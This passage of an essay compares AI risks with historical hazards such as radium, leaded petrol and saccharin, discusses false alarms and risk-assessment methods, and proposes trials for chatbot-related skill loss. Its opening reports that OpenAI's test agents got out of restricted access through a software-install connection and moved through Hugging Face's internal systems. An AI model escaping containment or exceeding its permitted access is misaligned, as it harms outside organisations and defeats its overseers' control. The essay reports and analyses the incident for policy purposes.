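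Other evidence weakens the reply. OpenAI had followed the advice to limit what its agents could reach, but they got out through the one narrow connection it had left them for installing software. OpenAI is also among the companies best placed to contain an AI model, so a hospital or town council that uses agents may not do better. Hugging Face had specialists, spare computing power and AI monitoring, all of which many organisations lack, and the agents still moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend.

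The incident also blurred the distinction that security planning relies on between attackers, who mean harm, and accidents, which do not adapt. OpenAI's test was an accident that adapted as an attack would. Its staff had to protect outsiders from their own experiment, which is more like the work of a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses than that of an ordinary software company. People still run such laboratories under rules, so this does not refute the normal-technology view, but it does mean that the rules for testing capable agents should be considerably stricter than those for most software.

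Speed is the greater difficulty. The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits the harm from an organisation's own use of AI, but even a firm that has never adopted AI can be attacked with other people's agents. Its defences must keep up with the most capable agents available to attackers, which improved a great deal between April and December.

The pace could increase further if AI speeds up AI research, the exception that Narayanan allows. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.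 However, much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and AI that assists researchers is still some way from replacing them.

Outsiders cannot check most of the basis for that finding. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR at least had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, which were better terms than the Bureau of Mines had when it studied leaded petrol.

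## What evidence would separate the two views

Electricity became safe enough for most people to stop thinking about it, while leaded petrol harmed children for decades as its makers asked for proof of harm. Each side can cite the history that supports its view without addressing the other. Comparing the cases on the same six questions shows where the cases differ.

| Technology | Benefit | How the harm arose | Time until harm showed | Exposed without choosing | Who held the evidence | Did changed practice remove the harm? |
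|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric wiring | Large | Accidents | Seconds to hours | Neighbours, passers-by | Insurers and inspectors | Mostly |
| Air travel | Large | Accidents | Seconds to hours | Few people | Public investigators | Mostly |
| Cars (crashes) | Large | Accidents, unsafe design | Seconds to hours | Pedestrians | Police and regulators | Partly |
| Radium dials | Real | Pointing brushes with the lips | Years to decades | Few people | The company, then a medical examiner | Almost entirely, for new workers |
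| Radium tonics | None | Ordinary use | Years to decades | Some hospital patients | Sellers and doctors | No |
| Leaded petrol | Real, but replaceable | Ordinary use | Years, rarely visible in one person | Nearly everyone | Scientists paid by industry | No |
| Asbestos | Real | Dust from ordinary work | Decades | Families, neighbours, later occupants | Inspectors and companies | Partly |
| PFAS | Real | Manufacture and ordinary use | Years to decades | People who drank the water | DuPont and 3M | Partly |
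| Chatbots for study | Depends on use | Ordinary use | Minutes to weeks; longer effects unknown | Pupils whose schools require them | Independent researchers and companies | In some trials |
| Chatbots as confidants | Uncertain | Ordinary use, often by vulnerable people | Weeks to months | Relatives | Mainly companies | Unknown |
| Coding assistants | Real | Errors, poor checking | Minutes to months | Customers | Employers | Partly |
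| Autonomous agents | Real | Agents exceeding their limits | Days | Other organisations | Developers and victims | Unknown |

The speed of the harm and access to evidence better explain why people kept some of these products and had to remove others. Wiring and aircraft injured people quickly and in plain view, whereas lead, asbestos and PFAS did so over years, while the companies that sold them controlled or contested much of the evidence. Usefulness does not explain the difference, because almost all of these products were useful. The number of deaths does not explain it either, because cars still kill more than a million people a year and few people want to ban them.

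Radium dials are an exception. The cancers were slow to appear, but a change in working practice prevented them in new workers. Slow harm is hard to discover, but careful use can still prevent it if people can drop the harmful step and keep the benefit, which drivers using leaded petrol could not do.

The uses of AI fall in different parts of the table. People often notice faulty code quickly, as they did the break-in at Hugging Face, but they more easily overlook when someone has failed to learn something. Delusions can take months to develop, and the company holds most of the records.

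### Why choosing an analogy proves little

This pattern comes from a handful of cases that people picked to support an argument. Radium and leaded petrol are famous because they went wrong. People rarely talk about products that caused widespread fear and turned out to be harmless.

Suppose 100 products caused alarm and 20 of them were dangerous. If people remember all 20 dangerous products but only five of the harmless ones, four-fifths of the alarms they recall were justified, although the true share was one-fifth. People in an industry who remember mainly the false alarms will underestimate that share.

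Guest cites the European Environment Agency's collection *Late lessons from early warnings* against AI companies. Its first volume covers hazards such as radiation, which was already injuring people in 1896, and asbestos. According to Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, every case in that volume involved a good warning that people had ignored. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. The volume is therefore good evidence of how institutions neglect warnings, but it cannot show how often warnings are right.

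An analogy can also suggest a policy. Bogen points out in Elicitation that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually want arms control and a small group of cleared experts, while people who compare it to electricity want investment and few obstacles. Her own comparison with chemicals supports having regulators measure exposure. Coming from an analogy does not make any of these policies wrong, but each needs evidence about AI itself.

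### Saccharin, a warning that turned out to be wrong

Saccharin is an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. A 1958 American law banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The Food and Drug Administration moved to ban saccharin in 1977, but Congress let manufacturers keep selling it with a warning notice, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a campaign group.

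*Saccharin's mostly sweet following* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that saccharin made up 3% or more of the rats' diet. A person who ate half a kilogram of food a day, not counting water, would need 15 grams of saccharin a day to match 3%, or roughly 400 sachets of sweetener.

Scientists later concluded that saccharin irritates rats' bladders through a mechanism that depends on the composition of rat urine. The International Agency for Research on Cancer decided in 1999 that this mechanism does not apply to people, according to OEHHA, California's environmental health agency. It moved saccharin to the category "not classifiable", meaning the evidence is insufficient to judge. In 2000 the US government removed saccharin from its list of probable carcinogens. The Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens* reported that Kenneth Olden, the director of the institute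 responsible, still called the original listing "a prudent, protective step".

Three years before the decision, a government advisory board had voted 4–3 to keep saccharin on the list, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*. The group's director argued that saccharin had also caused cancer in other organs in animals.

Like the rat experiments, short AI experiments could mislead by measuring a real effect that depends on unusual conditions. In the fractions trials, for instance, people lost the assistant without warning and gained nothing by persisting. An employee who loses access to AI has more time to adjust and better reasons to try.

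AI research has already produced at least one alarm that mattered less than people expected. Zittrain's example of hidden danger in 2019 was software that could be tricked into mistaking a cat for guacamole. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic who spent nearly a decade working on such tricks, writes in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025) that people did not really have to worry about this one. He does not regret the research, and most of his essay concerns harms he takes more seriously. Many people had also predicted that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but as of September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought this had not happened.

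### How common are false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that various writers had called false alarms and tried to find out whether the alarms were false. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and then compared each case with the conclusions of international scientific panels. Where no panel had examined the question, they used national reviews or journal articles.

They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (defined as 67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

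| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, and the feared returns of swine flu in 1976 and a maize disease in 1971. The precautions in the last two cases were vaccinating people and planting more maize, so only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved regulators restricting a product that was harmless to consumers.

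The swine flu vaccination campaign shows that precaution can injure people too. After twelve soldiers fell ill in New Jersey and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was several times more common among vaccinated people than among others. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

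The count first appeared in a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), published in the same journal, Cox objected that they had called many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. For example, they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as if it were a measurement, or a correlation as if it proved a cause. Their list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American food regulators consider safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

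Their definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can rarely be confident that something is harmless. They left mobile phones among the uncertain cases partly because most studies had covered less than ten years of use. Of the cases with a clear verdict, one in eight was a false alarm. But that figure covers only cases that critics of regulation had complained about, and nobody has drawn a fair sample of all warnings.

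The review shows that a confident claim of a false alarm is weak evidence of safety. One of the 88 cases was Teflon, the non-stick coating that DuPont made using PFOA. But the review does not support Hansen and Tickner's broader conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The harm from a false alarm depends on what people lose, and they lost little when saccharin carried a label and other sweeteners were available. Kaivanto (2025) argues that regulators of AI should consider both the harm of wrongly blocking a technology and the harm of wrongly allowing it. Kaivanto adds that the weaker forms of the precautionary and innovation principles both require this.

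### The Red Book's four steps

American officials faced a similar dispute over chemicals in the 1970s. Bogen recounts that federal agencies reached very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions. The National Academy of Sciences responded in 1983 with a report known as the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment, in which scientists estimate the harm, from risk management, in which officials weigh that estimate against costs and other considerations and decide what to do. Separating the two makes it harder to present a political choice as a scientific finding.

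The National Academies' chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* divides risk assessment into four steps. These steps can be applied to the suspicion that people who have chatbots write for them get worse at writing a clear argument on their own.

In **hazard identification**, researchers establish whether exposure can cause the harm. The Red Book treats good studies of people as the most convincing evidence, followed by animal experiments and quick laboratory tests. A chemical's resemblance to a known poison is useful mainly for choosing what to test next. Comparisons of AI with radium or the calculator are also evidence from resemblance. Short trials show that people often learn less when AI does the work for them, but most of these trials concern mathematics, programming or factual knowledge. The best-known experiment on writing had only nine people in the key group, so researchers have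 not yet established whether using AI can cause people to lose writing skill.

In a dose-response assessment, researchers measure how the loss changes with use. For chemicals, they usually have to extrapolate from large doses to small ones and from rats to people. For chatbots, they can study people directly but would have to extrapolate from weeks to years.

In an exposure assessment, researchers find out who uses chatbots to write, how often and for how long. Harvard's adoption tracker has a figure for working hours spent using AI, but the figure covers every kind of task and leaves out everyone under 18, although children are still learning to write.

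In **risk characterisation**, researchers combine the results of the previous two steps to estimate how many people lose skill and how much they lose, and state how uncertain the estimate is. This requires no new experiment, but nobody yet has the necessary numbers.

Ralph Nader, the lawyer who had criticised car manufacturers, distrusted this approach. Bogen quotes his complaint of "massive overcomplication and overabstraction", and Nader feared that calls for more measurement would become a permanent excuse for delay. The history of leaded petrol supports him, since Kehoe's demand for proof became such an excuse. A school can hold supervised writing exams without first completing a full risk assessment, and these exams cost little and would supply some of the missing numbers.

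### A threshold or a straight line

The estimate can depend heavily on an assumption about small doses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trial found that people who had a chatbot write for them ten hours a week scored 10 points lower on a writing test after a year than people who did not.

In a straight-line model, each weekly hour of use lowers a user's score by one point. In a threshold model, the first five hours do no harm and each further hour lowers the score by two points. Both models fit the trial exactly. The table applies them to a million users.

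| Hours a week | Users | Points lost each, straight line | Points lost each, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 250,000 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 10 | 10 |
| **Average loss** | | **2.2** | **0.5** |

If harm rises in a straight line with use, everyone loses something, and light and moderate users bear more than three-quarters of the total loss. If harm starts above a threshold, only 50,000 people lose anything, and a warning aimed at heavy users would cover all of them.

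A larger study could distinguish the two models, but the size needed depends on which users researchers study. If test scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers would need about 3,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss, but only about 220 in each for the same chance of detecting a four-point loss. They should therefore study moderate users first.

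The Red Book's committee faced a harder version of this problem. The largest animal study it knew of used 24,000 animals but could measure only the dose that raised the number of tumours by 1%, and regulators often cared about risks ten to a thousand times smaller. One chemical in that study seemed to have a threshold for bladder cancer, but the threshold disappeared when researchers plotted the same data on a finer scale.

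Choosing an analogy can mean making an unnoticed assumption about how harm rises with dose. The comparison with radium suggests a curve that is almost flat at low doses, while the comparison with lead suggests one that is steepest there. The committee had dismissed the second shape as biologically implausible for cancer, but lead turned out to follow it for a different kind of harm. Nobody knows which shape, if either, fits the loss of writing skill.

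The radiation dispute continues. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the straight-line model. Bogen saw the order as an attempt to change a scientific assumption to suit a policy. The commission kept the model because, it said, no accepted alternative was ready (Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). But it proposed to drop the rule that operators must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when doses are already below the legal limit.

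The limit for the public would stay at 100 millirems a year above background radiation, but operators would no longer have to try to reduce doses below 25 millirems. The average American receives about 620 millirems a year from all sources. The commission estimates that 100 millirems a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. If risk rises in proportion to dose, 25 millirems a year would cause about 875 cancer deaths among a million people, on top of the 200,000 expected anyway. If radiation causes cancer only above some threshold higher than 25 millirems a year, that dose would cause none.

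The commission still uses a model in which small doses do some harm, but it has proposed that operators need not work to prevent that harm. This is a decision about acceptable risk rather than a scientific finding. The proposal may be reasonable, since one radiation scientist told Pappas that operators had been pushing doses as low as possible and had forgotten the word "reasonably". The commission expected to finish the rule within months (McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

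### Where the method fits AI badly

A microgram of radium is the same dose for anyone who swallows it, but the effect of an hour with a chatbot depends on how a person uses it. A student who asks why her paragraph is confusing and then rewrites it may become a better writer, while one who pastes in the question and copies the answer avoids the practice. The dose-response curve could therefore show a benefit for some kinds of use and harm for others. The share of the work a person hands over would probably be a better measure of dose than hours, and researchers could estimate it from screen recordings or saved drafts.

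Models also change during a long study. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a model that anyone can download and using the same copy throughout. The model will be out of date by the end, but a result about giving hints instead of answers may still apply to newer models.

Keeping a control group from using AI is harder, as Shen and Tamkin found. If a third of the group secretly used it and suffered the full effect, the measured difference would shrink by a third. A trial designed to detect a loss of 0.2 standard deviations would then need about 880 people in each group instead of 390.

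Researchers can also take AI away from people who already use it, as Zhao and colleagues did, or compare versions of a chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did. But taking AI away may not reveal a loss that people do not recover from, and comparing versions cannot reveal a harm that they all cause.

### Tests that could tell the views apart

Each of these tests could come out in favour of either view.

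| Test | Result favouring ordinary management | Result favouring the radium comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial over several years, ending with a period without AI | Users do as well alone as the control group | Users do worse alone, although their work with AI looked good |
| Retests after people stop using AI | Any gap closes within weeks | The gap remains after months of practice |
| Random assignment to light, moderate or heavy use | Loss appears only with extreme or careless use | Loss grows with use and begins in light users |
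| Measurement of people who do not use AI | No effect, or errors that someone soon catches | Lasting losses that they cannot avoid |
| Independent access to company data | Outsiders confirm the company's findings | Outsiders find harm that the company missed or withheld |
| Trials of safeguards | People suffer less harm | The chatbot's replies improve but people do no better |

The multi-year trial should include a test without AI at the start. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell a student who never learned to write an argument from an adult who had forgotten how. They should also keep testing how well people work with AI. If people write much better reports at work with AI and slightly worse ones without it, some may reasonably accept that trade-off, as most people did with the calculator.

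Retesting matters because a performance gap on the first day without AI may only reflect impatience or lack of practice. The study of Polish doctors left this question open. If the gap closed within two weeks, a hospital could schedule regular work without AI. A gap that lasted a year would justify much stricter limits, especially for trainees.

Heavy users differ from light ones in many ways, so simply comparing them would not establish a dose-response relation. Any relation found may also depend on how researchers measure use, since daily hours and length of time as a user gave different results in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

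To measure effects on non-users, researchers would have to randomise whole classes or teams. They could give AI to a quarter of the people in some offices and to three-quarters in others, then see whether the staff without it spend more time correcting colleagues' work or have fewer people to ask for help. An experiment that compares individuals within one office would miss these effects, because the control group would be affected too.

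Access to company data is useful only if outside researchers choose the questions and publish whatever they find, without the company having the right of approval that Ethyl obtained from the Bureau of Mines. A company's refusal to grant such access would not prove that it was hiding harm, since it also has to protect its users' privacy. But the refusal would make its assurances less credible.

Companies could test safeguards most easily. When a company cannot introduce a new safeguard everywhere at once, it could choose at random which users receive it first. Consenting users could then report on their sleep, mood and contact with friends, and some could let researchers consult their medical records. OpenAI has shown that its chatbot's replies improved, but a trial like this could show whether its users are better off.

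Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest why so few AI researchers do such work. Anyone can identify offensive or dangerous text on the screen, and regulations often require companies to deal with it. A loss of skill happens in the user and may take many conversations to detect. Companies also have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less.

### What is under way, and what would change minds

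Harvard's tracker, the measurements that Kapoor and colleagues have promised and California's reports on crisis referrals will supply part of this evidence. The new estimates of dial workers' radium doses may also add to what is known about low doses, though only of radiation. None of these is a multi-year randomised trial measuring what people can do without AI.

Narayanan's exception for AI that automates AI research is a more definite condition than he and Kapoor gave in September 2025. They wrote then that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, and that any need to revise it was too far off to prepare for. But neither statement concerns slow harm to users, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that chatbots weakened everyone's writing and still call AI a normal technology.

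Glyph asks for data showing that AI is safe. His futzing fraction is a clear test of whether AI wastes time, but he has given no test of whether it damages the mind. Doctorow relies on what skilled programmers report, so evidence that they misjudge their own work, such as METR's first trial, counts directly against his view. Deming has already changed his mind about AI in education.

To make such changes of mind easier, Carlini recommends writing if-then statements in advance, which he does to "help keep my future self honest". For example, he might support the wide release of downloadable models as long as they cannot easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. He would then already have decided what to do if a model ever could.

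Glyph and Doctorow could do the same for a two-year trial of writing. Glyph might promise to stop warning adults about lost writing skill if users scored within three points of the control group after three months without AI. Doctorow might promise to stop deferring to users' own judgement on this question if the gap were larger. Three points is arbitrary, and they might prefer another threshold, but they would have to agree on a figure before either knew the result.
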